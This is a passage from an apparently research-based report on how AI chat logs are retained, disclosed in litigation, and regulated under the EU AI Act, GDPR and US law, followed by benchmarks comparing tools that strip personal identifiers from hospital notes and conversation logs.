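OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on 4 September 2026. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million chats. That is about one per 830,000 chats. The publishers argue that the deletions and substitutions skewed the sample. If OpenAI's figure is right, nearly all the people whose chats the lawyers received had done nothing the lawsuit was about. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reports that Judge Stein had not ruled by 2 November.

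### When the authorities know the name

The January ruling soon influenced *Heppner*, a case about one identified person. Judge Rakoff of the same New York court had to decide whether Heppner's exchanges with Claude were privileged, meaning that the law protected them from disclosure, as it does conversations with a lawyer. The judge held that they were not confidential. As O'Melveny explains, Heppner had to accept Anthropic's privacy policy to use Claude, and in that policy Anthropic reserves the right to give user data to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities".

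McGuireWoods' *When AI Isn't Privileged* (2026) reports that Judge Rakoff also cited the OpenAI ruling for the view that people have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily give to a platform that retains them. But the judges in the OpenAI case had relied on de-identification, a reduced sample and a protective order to protect users. De-identification doesn't protect a suspect whose name investigators already have, and they would need that person's whole history rather than a random sample. A suspect's exposure depends mainly on what the operator has kept and what the law lets investigators demand.

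### New uses and unintended readers

OpenAI had already used some of the chats in the New York case in a way that the people who wrote them probably never imagined. According to the News Plaintiffs, by June 2023 OpenAI had assembled 78 million de-identified conversations for Project Giraffe, an internal effort to examine how its models repeated copyrighted text. The 88 million logs covered by Judge Wang's March 2026 order probably consist of that collection and another of 10 million. A question someone asked in early 2023 may therefore have been used in an engineering test and then given to the opposing lawyers in a lawsuit.

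Training is the more common form of reuse. King and colleagues found that four of the six companies they studied appear to train on children's chats, as well as on customer data from their other products. A parent who lets a child use a chatbot for homework might accept a safety log but object to the company training on the child's chats.

King and colleagues also describe accidental publication. When ChatGPT users shared chats with others, OpenAI posted the conversations on the web, where search engines could index them. It removed the feature after a public backlash. Amazon also posted shared chats from its Nova chatbot for indexing, but removed the user's name. If Dr Osei had shared the draft discharge letter, removing the doctor's name would do little to protect the patient, Tomasz Wierzba, who is named in the text.

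### How often people disclose sensitive things

*Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) analysed shared conversations from ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google's chatbot to measure how much private data people disclosed, how much of it was high-risk, and how disclosures varied with the length and progress of a conversation.

Rates from shared chats probably don't apply to a full log, because people are less likely to share the conversations that would embarrass them most. A shared sample may therefore understate how often health, sex or suicide comes up. The half-million Copilot conversations that Costa-Gomes and colleagues studied don't show how common these topics are overall either, since all of them were about health.

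Even if only one chat in 1,000 mentioned suicidal thoughts, a production of 20 million chats would contain 20,000 such chats. An operator can make the same estimate for its own service by having a few authorised staff read a small random sample of chats and count the disclosures.

### Whether logging makes people hold back

A log can harm people even if nobody steals or reads it, because those who know it exists may avoid asking for help. Many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 because of Anthropic's 30-day rule, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes reasoning tests for AI, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because that would have exposed its private test questions.

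These customers had secrets to protect and often had contracts that promised zero retention, so their refusals are poor evidence of how a person with a medical question would act. They also knew about the rule, whereas King and colleagues point out that consumers rarely read privacy policies, let alone understand them correctly. Someone who doesn't know that a company keeps chats has no reason to avoid a subject, but may be unpleasantly surprised later.

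An operator could measure the effect by showing a clear notice about logging to a random half of new users and comparing how often the two groups ask about health, debt or sex. Software could count the topics without keeping the text. The operator would also need to count the users who left after reading the notice, because they would leave no conversations to compare.

### What a shorter retention window can prevent

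The Vyro leak can help estimate how much a shorter retention window helps. Suppose a database stays open for 200 days, roughly the time between February and September. A thief who copies it once gets the conversations retained at that moment, while one who keeps returning also gets everything users write during the 200 days.

| Retention window | Copied once | Copied throughout 200 days |
|---|---|---|
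| 3 days | 3 days of messages | 203 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 230 days |
| 365 days | 365 days | 565 days |

Cutting the retention period from 30 days to three means that a thief who copies an exposed database once gets 90% fewer conversations, but one who copies it continuously gets only 12% fewer. Discovering the exposure quickly does more to limit continuous copying than shortening retention does.

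Shorter retention also limits harms that depend on a long history. An employer can't work out Dr Osei's habits from three days of entries, and an investigator can't read last year's questions if the operator deleted them. A company can't find a new use for text it no longer has, although deleting the log won't remove any copies already in a training set.

Some harms can result from a moment's access to the log. A stranger who reads one entry about the Wierzba family learns the diagnosis, Ania's risk and her telephone number. A stolen password works until somebody changes it. Once a search engine or another reader has copied a published chat, the operator can delete its own version but not the copy. Leaving the detail out of the log or stopping people from opening it helps more against these harms than deleting the log afterwards.

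Deleting conversations after a short period only partly protects them from court orders. In May 2025, a preservation order suspended OpenAI's 30-day deletion for most consumer accounts. OpenAI could not produce chats it had already erased, but it had to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted. Early deletion also helps only if the operator was free to delete the records.

ZDR customers avoided the problem, but customers under the newer arrangements, who store the text themselves for the provider's monitoring software to scan, may not. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that neither company has addressed whether someone suing the AI provider could obtain logs from a customer's servers.

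## Checking what the law requires to be kept and deleted

Before setting a deletion date, an operator has to know which records the law requires it to keep and which it must delete. Two European Union laws matter most for interaction logs. The AI Act, mainly a product safety law, requires some AI systems to record events. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what organisations may do with information about people, including how long they may keep it. Neither law requires an operator to keep every conversation. In the United States, a narrower duty to report child sexual abuse material can override a promise of zero data retention (ZDR).

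### The AI Act's logging duties

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, such as sorting job applicants. Annex I lists product laws, including the one on medical devices, and an AI system covered by one of those laws can also be high-risk. An ordinary chatbot usually falls outside both annexes. Suppose Dr Osei's hospital is in the EU. Its assistant would be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment. That is more likely if its maker intends it to suggest diagnoses than if it only drafts letters.

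According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must be designed to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and supervising its operation.

Article 12 does not mention prompts or conversations. It requires input data to be logged only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a camera with a watchlist. Those logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. They do not have to include faces that matched nobody.

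It is debatable whether recording events without their content is enough for a system that works in text. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors falls short, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from people who do not exercise the oversight they were given. If so, keeping more text would not solve the whole problem. The hospital could record whether Osei opened, edited and signed the draft, and it would not need to keep the letter to do so.

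Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the automatically generated logs that it controls. Article 26(6) places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless provided otherwise in other law, "in particular in Union law on the protection of personal data" (European Commission AI Act Service Desk, *Article 26*). A hospital that uses a system therefore has no logs to keep under Article 26(6) if only the supplier controls them.

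Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform. Some of this data may come from deployers. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* sets no retention period and does not mention conversations. A provider might meet much of this duty with error counts, complaints and repeated tests.

| Article | Who | Duty | Minimum period | Is conversation text mentioned? |
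|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build a system that can log relevant events | None stated | No, but biometric matches require the input |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls | Six months | No |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs it controls | Six months | No |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse performance data | None stated | No |

### When the duties apply

The six-month duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed Articles 12, 19 and 26 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, without changing their wording.

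Many systems will have longer to comply. If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only once someone significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A public hospital that bought a high-risk assistant in 2027 and never had it redesigned might therefore have no logging duty under the Act until 2030.

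Article 72 of the Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk have been postponed, so providers probably have little to do under Article 72 for now. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

Another part of the omnibus may already affect monitoring. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned certain AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Providers of systems that aren't intended for this but could foreseeably do it must have adequate safeguards and correct any misuse they observe or hear about. The regulation's introductory text lists abuse detection as one possible safeguard and says that following up misuse should comply fully with privacy law. An image generator's provider therefore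 has a legal reason to look for abuse even if the system isn't high-risk, but the ban doesn't specify how long to keep logs.

The Commission's AI Office can also order an operator to keep any data it considers necessary to judge compliance. This power covers most systems a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which should include ChatGPT and Claude. Such an order could suspend a 30-day deletion rule, as the New York court's preservation order did. Unlike the newspapers' lawyers, the AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act.

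### What the GDPR limits

The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, apart from special provisions on bias testing and supervised trials. Four GDPR duties matter most for logging AI interactions.

Under the GDPR, an operator may collect only the personal data its purpose requires (data minimisation) and may keep it in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). The GDPR gives no number of days, so the operator has to justify its own period. People can ask the operator to erase data it no longer needs, but it may refuse if EU or national law obliges it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. The operator must also assess the impact before it starts any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people, such as storing health data on a large scale.

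If the assistant is high-risk, the AI Act may require the hospital to keep the part of Osei's log entry that records the assistant opening a patient's chart at 22:47, but it doesn't require the hospital to keep Ania Wierzba's telephone number or her decision about the genetic test. If Ania asked the hospital to erase her data, it could probably refuse to delete the record of the event, but it would need another reason to keep her number.

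Ania's request would also be awkward to carry out. She has no account, so the hospital would have to search the text for her name. If software had already removed the names but missed the sentence about her decision, the hospital might not be able to find that sentence.

Some of the paperwork required by the AI Act and the GDPR overlaps. Deployers of high-risk systems must use the provider's instructions when they carry out a GDPR impact assessment. The omnibus lets them reuse parts of that assessment in the separate fundamental rights assessment that the AI Act requires of some deployers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which represents the EU's data protection authorities, considers a GDPR impact assessment likely to be mandatory once a very large online platform has identified systemic risks under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms (*Guidelines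 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, 2026).

### Testing a safety log for legitimate interest

The GDPR requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. Once the AI Act's duties apply, an operator can keep records of the required events on the basis that the law obliges it to. That basis doesn't cover the full text of conversations if the law requires only events. A private company would usually rely on "legitimate interest" to keep the text. Public authorities can't use legitimate interest for their public tasks, so a public hospital would need a different basis.

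The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) set out three conditions that an organisation must meet. It must pursue a legitimate interest, it must need the personal data to do so, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest. The guidelines cover collecting training data, but the same test applies to a log.

An operator has to start with a purpose specific enough to test, such as "detecting the use of stolen keys" rather than "safety". The EDPB accepts legitimate interest as a possible basis for platforms that voluntarily look for illegal content. Businesses and other respondents to its consultation welcomed this position (EDPB, 2026). The EDPB's position is probably the closest official guidance to AI safety monitoring, though AI companies also look for behaviour that is often legal, such as probing a model's safeguards.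 Product improvement is a separate purpose from safety, so a hospital in Europe with a log that serves both, as Duke's does, would have to justify each.

Necessity is harder to show. In the earlier example of a million accounts, keeping text only above a score threshold would expose at most about 1,000 ordinary users. If that caught almost as many attackers as keeping all the text for 30 days, the company would struggle to justify keeping everyone's text.

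The company could reply that scores miss some kinds of misuse, but it would need figures to show how much. The EDPB says that organisations taking measures to protect minors on platforms must demonstrate that their processing is necessary and proportionate. An AI company should expect to have to demonstrate the same for its log.

The balance depends on who is in the log and what they could reasonably expect. A user who has seen a clear notice may expect a short safety log, but Ania never saw a notice. Safeguards count in the operator's favour, and one example from the EDPB is not collecting certain categories of data. People can also object to processing based on legitimate interest, and the operator must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Investigating an account for theft would be a compelling reason, but the operator would have a much weaker case for keeping three-week-old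 questions about a rash.

Even a log that passes all three steps may be unlawful if it contains health data. The GDPR prohibits using health data unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. A hospital can usually rely on the exception for providing and managing care. A consumer chatbot can ask its users for explicit consent, but a user can't consent for a sister whose diagnosis they type in. The omnibus created a new permission to process sensitive data, but only to detect and correct bias.

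### Coded logs after EDPS v SRB

Replacing names with codes can take a log outside the GDPR for one organisation but not for another. The leading case began when the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handled the failure, collected comments from affected shareholders and sent them in coded form to the valuation firm Deloitte. PPC Land reports that the SRB had not disclosed this sharing in its privacy statement. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, took up the matter.

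According to Joshi, Brookes and Young (2026), the EU Court of Justice ruled on 4 September 2025 that pseudonymised data is not automatically personal data for every recipient. The same dataset can be personal for the organisation that holds the key and anonymous for one that has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The SRB still had a duty to tell shareholders who would receive their data, because the court assessed that duty from the SRB's own position, and the SRB could identify the shareholders.

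Suppose the hospital replaces Tomasz Wierzba's name with P-17 in the log and sends it to an outside auditor. The log is still personal data for the hospital, which has the key linking the two. For the auditor, a list of times, tool names and error codes might well be anonymous if the auditor can't obtain the key. The full prompt probably would not be, because it describes a 58-year-old man from Hollin Bridge with Huntington's disease. The ruling is therefore more useful for sharing event logs than for sharing conversations.

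An AI company that replaces account names with codes but keeps the table linking them is in the same position as the hospital. The codes reduce the harm from a leak and count in the company's favour in the balancing test, but the company still has to comply with the GDPR.

Official guidance on the ruling is not yet settled. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft dated 7 July, confirm that data may be anonymous for one entity and not for another. SKW Schwarz (2026), a German law firm, reported that the consultation on the draft would run until 30 October. The Commission has proposed writing its own interpretation of the ruling into law. *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected that approach in February 2026. Talks on the GDPR changes were still under way in July.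 For now, an operator that treats its coded conversations as anonymous takes a considerable legal risk.

### Reporting duties in the United States

US law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) requires electronic service providers to report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children any child sexual abuse material they detect. As de Mello Barreto explains, it does not require them to search for this material. This distinction has helped the law survive challenges under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable government searches. One federal appeals court held that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching".

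The exception to ZDR for such images therefore results partly from a company's choice to scan for them. OpenAI finds them by scanning images and files when customers submit them, and a provider that never scanned would find less to report. De Mello Barreto warns that a duty to report without a duty to search may encourage companies not to look. OpenAI also makes customers with ZDR responsible for any moderation and reporting requirements that apply to them.

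Other exceptions are contractual, so a customer that checked only what the law requires would miss them. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw ZDR from a customer for particular models if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It must first notify the customer in writing. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read that content.

Federal law permits monitoring for most other misuse but doesn't require it. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act restricts companies' access to users' communications, with exceptions for consent, ordinary business activity and protecting the provider's rights and property. It also allows a provider to contact the authorities if the provider reasonably believes someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury. De Mello Barreto concluded in March 2025 that AI providers had legal ways to share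 information about threats but no clear obligation to do so. A hospital must also follow HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which has its own standards for de-identified records. Operators also need to check state laws, which may add duties for particular uses.

A new law could require AI companies to report or keep more than they must now. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have required developers to report AI safety incidents within 72 hours, but not to monitor users. De Mello Barreto also considers a law modeled on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to keep records of customers' identities and transactions. The Supreme Court upheld that act in 1974, partly because the government still needed legal process to see the records. But conversations with an AI system reveal much more than bank transfers do, and the court has since given stronger protection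 to digital records such as phone locations. A law requiring companies to keep every conversation might therefore be unconstitutional.

### Where safety and privacy law conflict

*EU AI Act* (Fazlioglu, 2026) describes "tension and inconsistency" between the AI Act, a product safety law, and the GDPR, a law on fundamental rights. For logs, the conflict is smaller than this contrast suggests, because the AI Act requires systems to record events and makes its six-month minimum for keeping logs subject to data protection law. The following event log of Osei's request would largely satisfy both laws.

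| Event | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Time and system version | 14 October 2026, 22:47; version 3.2 |
| User | U-203 |
| Tool used | Patient record search |
| Opened record matches requested record | Yes |
| Doctor edited the draft before signing | Yes |
| Safety alert | None |

The hospital can still link U-203 to Osei, so it must protect the entry as personal data and limit who can use it to study the doctor's working hours. But nobody could learn about Tomasz's illness or Ania's decision from the entry. The matching field serves the same purpose as the comparison log that Xu and colleagues tested.

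This log would not reveal a wrong dose in the letter if the assistant had opened the right record. Someone would have to compare the letter with the record. The hospital could do this for a small sample and delete the text after the check, or keep the text only when a doctor reports a problem. Either would be easier to defend under the GDPR than keeping every letter for six months, but the hospital would miss some errors. If regulators decided that Article 12 of the AI Act required enough records for an investigator to reconstruct any such error, that requirement would conflict with the GDPR.

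Guidance on this may come by the end of the year. IAPP (2026), the privacy professionals' association, reported in June that the Commission and the EDPB were preparing joint guidelines on the two laws and might adopt a final version by then.

Sensitive information about third parties in consumer chats is harder to deal with. A company may have good reason to keep a flagged conversation in which a user threatens a former partner and describes the partner's mental illness. The partner has not consented, and none of the GDPR's exceptions for health data clearly covers general monitoring by a private company. Removing the details of the illness would help, but it might also remove evidence that the threat was credible.

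The GDPR accepts a legal obligation as a basis for keeping data only if the obligation comes from EU law or the national law of a European country. The US reporting duty in § 2258A does not qualify, so a company that keeps a European user's image because of it needs another basis under the GDPR.

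## Removing identifiers automatically and measuring the misses

An operator that keeps conversation text can use software to remove names, numbers and addresses before its staff read it. Researchers have studied such software for two decades, mostly on hospital notes. Hospitals want to share notes for research, and HIPAA, the US health privacy law, no longer restricts a record once they have de-identified it.

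### HIPAA's two routes

HIPAA gives hospitals two ways to de-identify a record, called Safe Harbor and Expert Determination. Safe Harbor requires a hospital to remove 18 types of identifier for the patient and the patient's relatives, employers and household members.

| Group | Types of identifier |
|---|---|
| People, places and dates | Names; places smaller than a state; dates more exact than a year, and ages over 89 |
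| Contact details | Telephone numbers; fax numbers; email addresses |
| Official numbers | Social security numbers; medical record numbers; health plan numbers; account numbers; certificate and licence numbers |
| Devices and online addresses | Vehicle identifiers; device identifiers; web addresses; IP addresses |
| The body | Fingerprints and other biometrics; full-face photographs |
| Anything else | Any other unique number, characteristic or code |

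Safe Harbor also requires that the hospital have no actual knowledge that the remaining details could identify the patient. Expert Determination replaces the list with the judgment of someone with statistical expertise, who decides that the risk of identification is very small and documents the reasons. The expert might let a hospital keep exact dates, or tell it to remove a rare diagnosis that Safe Harbor would let it keep.

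If Dr Osei's hospital were American, Safe Harbor would require it to remove Tomasz and Ania Wierzba's names and telephone numbers, the record number, Hollin Bridge and the exact dates. The patient's age, his diagnosis and Ania's decision not to take the test could stay, though someone might still trace the family from those details.

Most accuracy research tests tools against Safe Harbor because its list of identifiers makes scoring easy. Annotators mark every listed identifier in a set of notes, and the researchers count how many a tool found. The list is still open to interpretation. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) argues that the last item covers local shorthand such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, which a tool built for another hospital is unlikely to recognise.

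### From word lists to language models

The oldest tools use patterns and dictionaries. A pattern for five digits, a space and six digits matches many British mobile numbers, and a list of surnames catches "Wierzba" only if it includes that name. On 100 cancer notes from Texas Children's Hospital, Palacios and colleagues found that patterns alone had 96% precision but only 57% recall.

Adding dictionaries finds more names but also removes more ordinary words, and the size of this tradeoff varies with the text. Philter, which Norgeot and colleagues published in 2020, uses both rules and dictionaries. Burkin (2026), in *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, retested it on two kinds of hospital note. In discharge summaries, Philter found 99% of the identifiers, and 72% of its detections were correct. In nurses' notes from intensive care, it found 91% of the identifiers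 but made about 14 wrong detections for every correct one.

Trained taggers learn from notes in which people have already marked the identifiers. They label each word as, for example, a patient's name, a date or ordinary text, and use the neighbouring words to decide whether "May" is a month or a person. The 2014 i2b2 shared task gave competing teams the same marked notes so their scores could be compared. That collection of 1,304 notes and 28,867 identifiers is still a common training set and benchmark. *SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is now over a decade old and covers a narrow range of patients.

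The operator of a general language model describes the identifiers in an instruction instead of supplying marked notes, and can revise the instruction when the model makes mistakes. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 211 of the 5,322 identifiers in the Texas notes, including 61 local ones such as hospital abbreviations and building names. Palacios and colleagues added four categories of local identifiers to the instruction, which reduced the local misses from 61 to 13. Average precision fell from 88% to 81% because the model also began removing clinical details. Adding examples of what to leave alone raised it to 83%. The researchers took the categories and examples from errors in these notes, so another hospital should expect a smaller improvement at first.

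Asking a model to rewrite a whole note is risky, because it may change more than the identifiers. Kuo, Soltan and colleagues report in *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (2025) that one small model, Gemma-7b, invented medical history and treatment advice, which would be false evidence in a safety log. Burkin's toolkit uses the language model only to list the identifiers. Ordinary software then finds and replaces them, and ignores any item on the list that doesn't appear in the note.

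Hybrids combine several methods and remove whatever any of them finds. On Burkin's development set of nursing notes, a language model alone found 95.6% of identifiers and a clinical tagger found 87.0%. Together they found 98.7%, mainly because the tagger recognised places the model missed, but precision fell from 88% to 57%. When Burkin asked the language model to review its own findings, it discarded about a quarter of the true identifiers. Palacios and colleagues tried 14 arrangements with several models or several passes, and none balanced precision and recall better than one pass with a good instruction.

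### Hiding the misses among realistic fakes

Software can replace an identifier with a blank, a label such as "[NAME]", or a realistic fake. With blanks or labels, a missed name stands out because every name left in the text is real. If the software instead catches 98% of names and replaces them with fakes, only about one in 50 of the names a reader sees is real, and nothing marks the real ones. Researchers call this "hiding in plain sight".

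When Posada and colleagues released a set of Stanford notes, they replaced names with other plausible names and record numbers with fake numbers of the same length. They also moved all of a patient's dates by the same amount, between 3 and 90 days, so that a researcher could still see, for example, that a fever began two days after an operation.

Replacing identifiers with fakes doesn't reduce the number that the tool misses. A neighbour who searches the text for "Wierzba" will still find it if the tool missed it. Fakes can also mislead safety reviewers, who may take a fake date or record number for the one the assistant used. The operator would have to mark the log as altered and use the same fake for the same record throughout, or reviewers could no longer check that the assistant opened the right chart.

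### Results on hospital notes

The table gives results from four tests. Their percentages are not directly comparable because the researchers counted differently. Burkin counts an identifier as found if the tool covers any part of it, Posada and colleagues require the tool to cover 80% of the identifier's characters, and Kuo and colleagues score each word separately.

| Test | Tool or person | Recall | Precision |
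|---|---|---|---|
| Kuo and colleagues: 3,650 UK records | One clinician compared with another | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| | Microsoft Azure's de-identification service | 95.0% | 92.8% |
| | GPT-4 (early 2024) with ten examples | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| Palacios and colleagues: 100 US children's cancer notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6, basic instruction | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| | OpenMed PII, a trained tagger | 80.1% | 69.4% |
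| Burkin: 1,307 US nursing notes | Language model, tagger and patterns | 98.9% | 54.3% |
| | Language model and patterns | 96.5% | 83.2% |
| | Stanford/Penn, a trained tagger | 96.1% | 63.6% |
| Posada and colleagues: 1,381 US notes of many kinds | Small tagger that runs on a workstation | 88% | 89% |

The best tools find identifiers almost as well as a careful clinician, but clinicians miss some too. Whenever the two clinicians in Kuo and colleagues' study disagreed, one had overlooked an identifier, and they agreed once someone pointed it out.

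Annotators' oversights make tools hard to score. The language models in the Texas test removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and these were first counted as false alarms. An expert checked 49 of them and judged all 49 to be real identifiers. Palacios and colleagues then marked more identifiers in the ten notes with the most disagreement, and the basic instruction's recall on those notes fell from 97% to 85%. The fall would be smaller in other notes. Still, comparing a tool with annotators who overlook 1% of identifiers cannot show that it has 99.9% recall.

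An overall percentage also doesn't show which types of identifiers a tool misses. Dates made up 72% of the identifiers in the Texas notes, so a tool that found every date and nothing else would have 72% recall. Posada and colleagues report results by type for four language models. One, GPT-OSS 120B, found 97% of dates and 96% of telephone numbers but only 58% of locations. None of the four found more than 66% of locations.

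### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free tagger small enough to run on a laptop, so operators can clean logs without sending the text anywhere. It looks for eight categories, including people, addresses, private dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI reported 94.04% precision and 98.04% recall on PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark in six languages. It also said that Privacy Filter was not an anonymisation tool or a substitute for human review in medicine.

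A day later, *Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter* (Steele, 2026) reported far worse results on more than 500 real documents. At its default settings, the tool found 38% of the identifiers in health records and 10% of those on web pages. Steele is head of AI at Tonic.ai, which sells a rival tool called Textual. Tonic chose the documents, and they resembled the data its customers send, which gave Textual an advantage.

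Part of the dispute concerns the operating point, a setting that decides how readily the tool marks text as an identifier. Privacy Filter scores every token (a word or part of one) for each category and for "ordinary text", and a second step chooses the most plausible sequence of labels. An operator can make the tool mark more text by penalizing sequences that stay in ordinary text, or less by penalizing sequences that leave it. Steele says that OpenAI chose a cautious default because removing too much makes text useless. Steele tried 30 settings on four short examples and got the tool to catch 14 of their 15 identifiers, but it then marked five times as much text, including "our" and "please" as people's names. Steele had chosen the four examples to show failures, so they can't give a general rate.

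Burkin's test is more independent, though it also compares Privacy Filter with the author's own toolkit, which is free. At default settings, Privacy Filter found 33% of identifiers in the nursing notes and 29% in the discharge summaries, even lower than Steele's 38%. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested it on 32 mostly synthetic benchmarks. By contrast, on most of those meant for privacy tools, it found 70% to 85% of identifiers but marked too much other text. On invented medical questions, it found 82% of identifiers, but only 32% of what it marked was correct.

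These results probably differ because the text and the definition of an identifier differ. Real nursing notes are terse and full of abbreviations, while synthetic benchmarks tend to have complete sentences. Safe Harbor covers the date of every scan and admission, whereas Privacy Filter looks for dates that identify a private person, such as a birth date, and has no category for hospital names. Some of Privacy Filter's "misses" in hospital notes are therefore details that OpenAI didn't design it to remove, but they still remain in the log.

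The 98.04% is also a share of tokens, not of whole identifiers. If a tool removes five of the six tokens in an address and leaves the name of the town, its recall for that address is 83%, but a reader can still tell which town the person lives in. A long address also counts for more than a short surname. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) gives results for each language that appear to count whole identifiers, and recall ranges from 94% for Dutch to 97% for French.

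Training the tool further on local examples helps a lot. Steele trained it on labelled documents drawn equally from health records, legal documents, call transcripts and web pages. On health records, training with 100 of these mixed documents made almost no difference, 500 brought the tool close to Textual, and 2,000 made the two equal. A hospital might be able to label a few hundred of its own records, but a company whose users write about all kinds of subjects would find it much harder to collect representative examples.

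### From recall to leaking documents

A tool with high recall can still leave identifiers in many documents. If a note contains 20 identifiers and the tool finds each independently with a probability of 98%, it finds all 20 with a probability of 0.98^20, or 67%, so 33% of such notes still contain at least one. The table gives the share of documents that still contain an identifier at other recalls and lengths. Osei's log entry has ten direct identifiers, and a long agent trace could easily have 200.

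| Recall | 10 identifiers | 20 identifiers | 200 identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 18% | 33% | 98% |
| 99.5% | 5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 2% | 18% |

A tool would need a recall of 99.95%, or one miss in every 2,000 identifiers, to leak identifiers from fewer than 1% of notes that contain 20 identifiers each. None of the tools in the hospital tests came near that recall.

The misses are not really independent. A tool that doesn't recognise "Wierzba" as a surname will probably miss it every time, and one that doesn't recognise a hospital's pager numbers will miss all of them. In 1,000 notes with 20 identifiers each, a tool with 98% recall misses 400 identifiers. If the misses are independent, about 332 notes leak at least one identifier. If every miss falls in a different note, 400 notes do, but if the tool misses every identifier in 20 notes and none in the others, only those 20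 do. Assuming independence therefore gives close to the worst case for the number of leaking notes.

When misses cluster, fewer people are exposed, but each is exposed more badly. A stranger can identify someone much more easily from a name, a telephone number and a town in one note than from the same details spread across three people's notes. The same patients may also be exposed repeatedly, because a surname that the tool doesn't recognize appears in every note about that patient.

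Clustering also reduces the benefit of using several tools, because they tend to miss the same identifiers. Two tools with 98% recall would together miss only one identifier in 2,500 if their misses were independent. On Burkin's development notes, the language model and the tagger together missed 1.3% of identifiers, more than twice the 0.6% expected by chance. Palacios and colleagues found that their four best language models shared 20% of their misses, mostly ambiguous partial dates and local identifiers. If the misses had been independent, the share would have been well below 0.1%.

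Once a tool has found "Wierzba" in one place, software can search for it everywhere else in the entry. A hospital can also search the log for the name and numbers in the patient's chart, though this may add little to a good tool. On a second set of 49 notes, Stanford's TiDE found about 97% of identifiers whether or not Palacios and colleagues gave it a list of each patient's details.

An operator can directly measure how many redacted conversations still contain identifiers, instead of calculating this from recall. If two people read 300 randomly chosen conversations after redaction and find no identifiers, the operator can be 95% confident that the true share is below 1%, provided the readers missed nothing.

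### Other hospitals, other languages and other names

Tools for removing identifiers often perform worse on data from a new source. The small tagger that Posada and colleagues trained on Stanford notes found 79% of hospital names there but only 39% in the i2b2 notes. Its detection rate for doctors' names fell much less, from 90% to 85%. Burkin cites an earlier test in which a tagger trained on the i2b2 notes found 39% of the names in the nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97%.

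A tool can be less accurate at removing identifiers from one type of report than another, even within the same hospital group. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, was 0.95 on Oxford's pathology reports but 0.67 on its reports of bone and joint X-rays. The pathology reports follow a template, whereas the X-ray reports are free text and mention many fractures named after people.

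Training a tagger on local records can improve its recall for one type of identifier and reduce it for another. In Kuo and colleagues' study, AnonCAT, a tagger made for UK records, at first found 24% of telephone numbers because it missed the hospitals' internal extensions. After training on 365 records, it found 99% of telephone numbers, but its recall for names fell from 98% to 79%. An operator that retrains a tool therefore has to test it again on every category of identifier.

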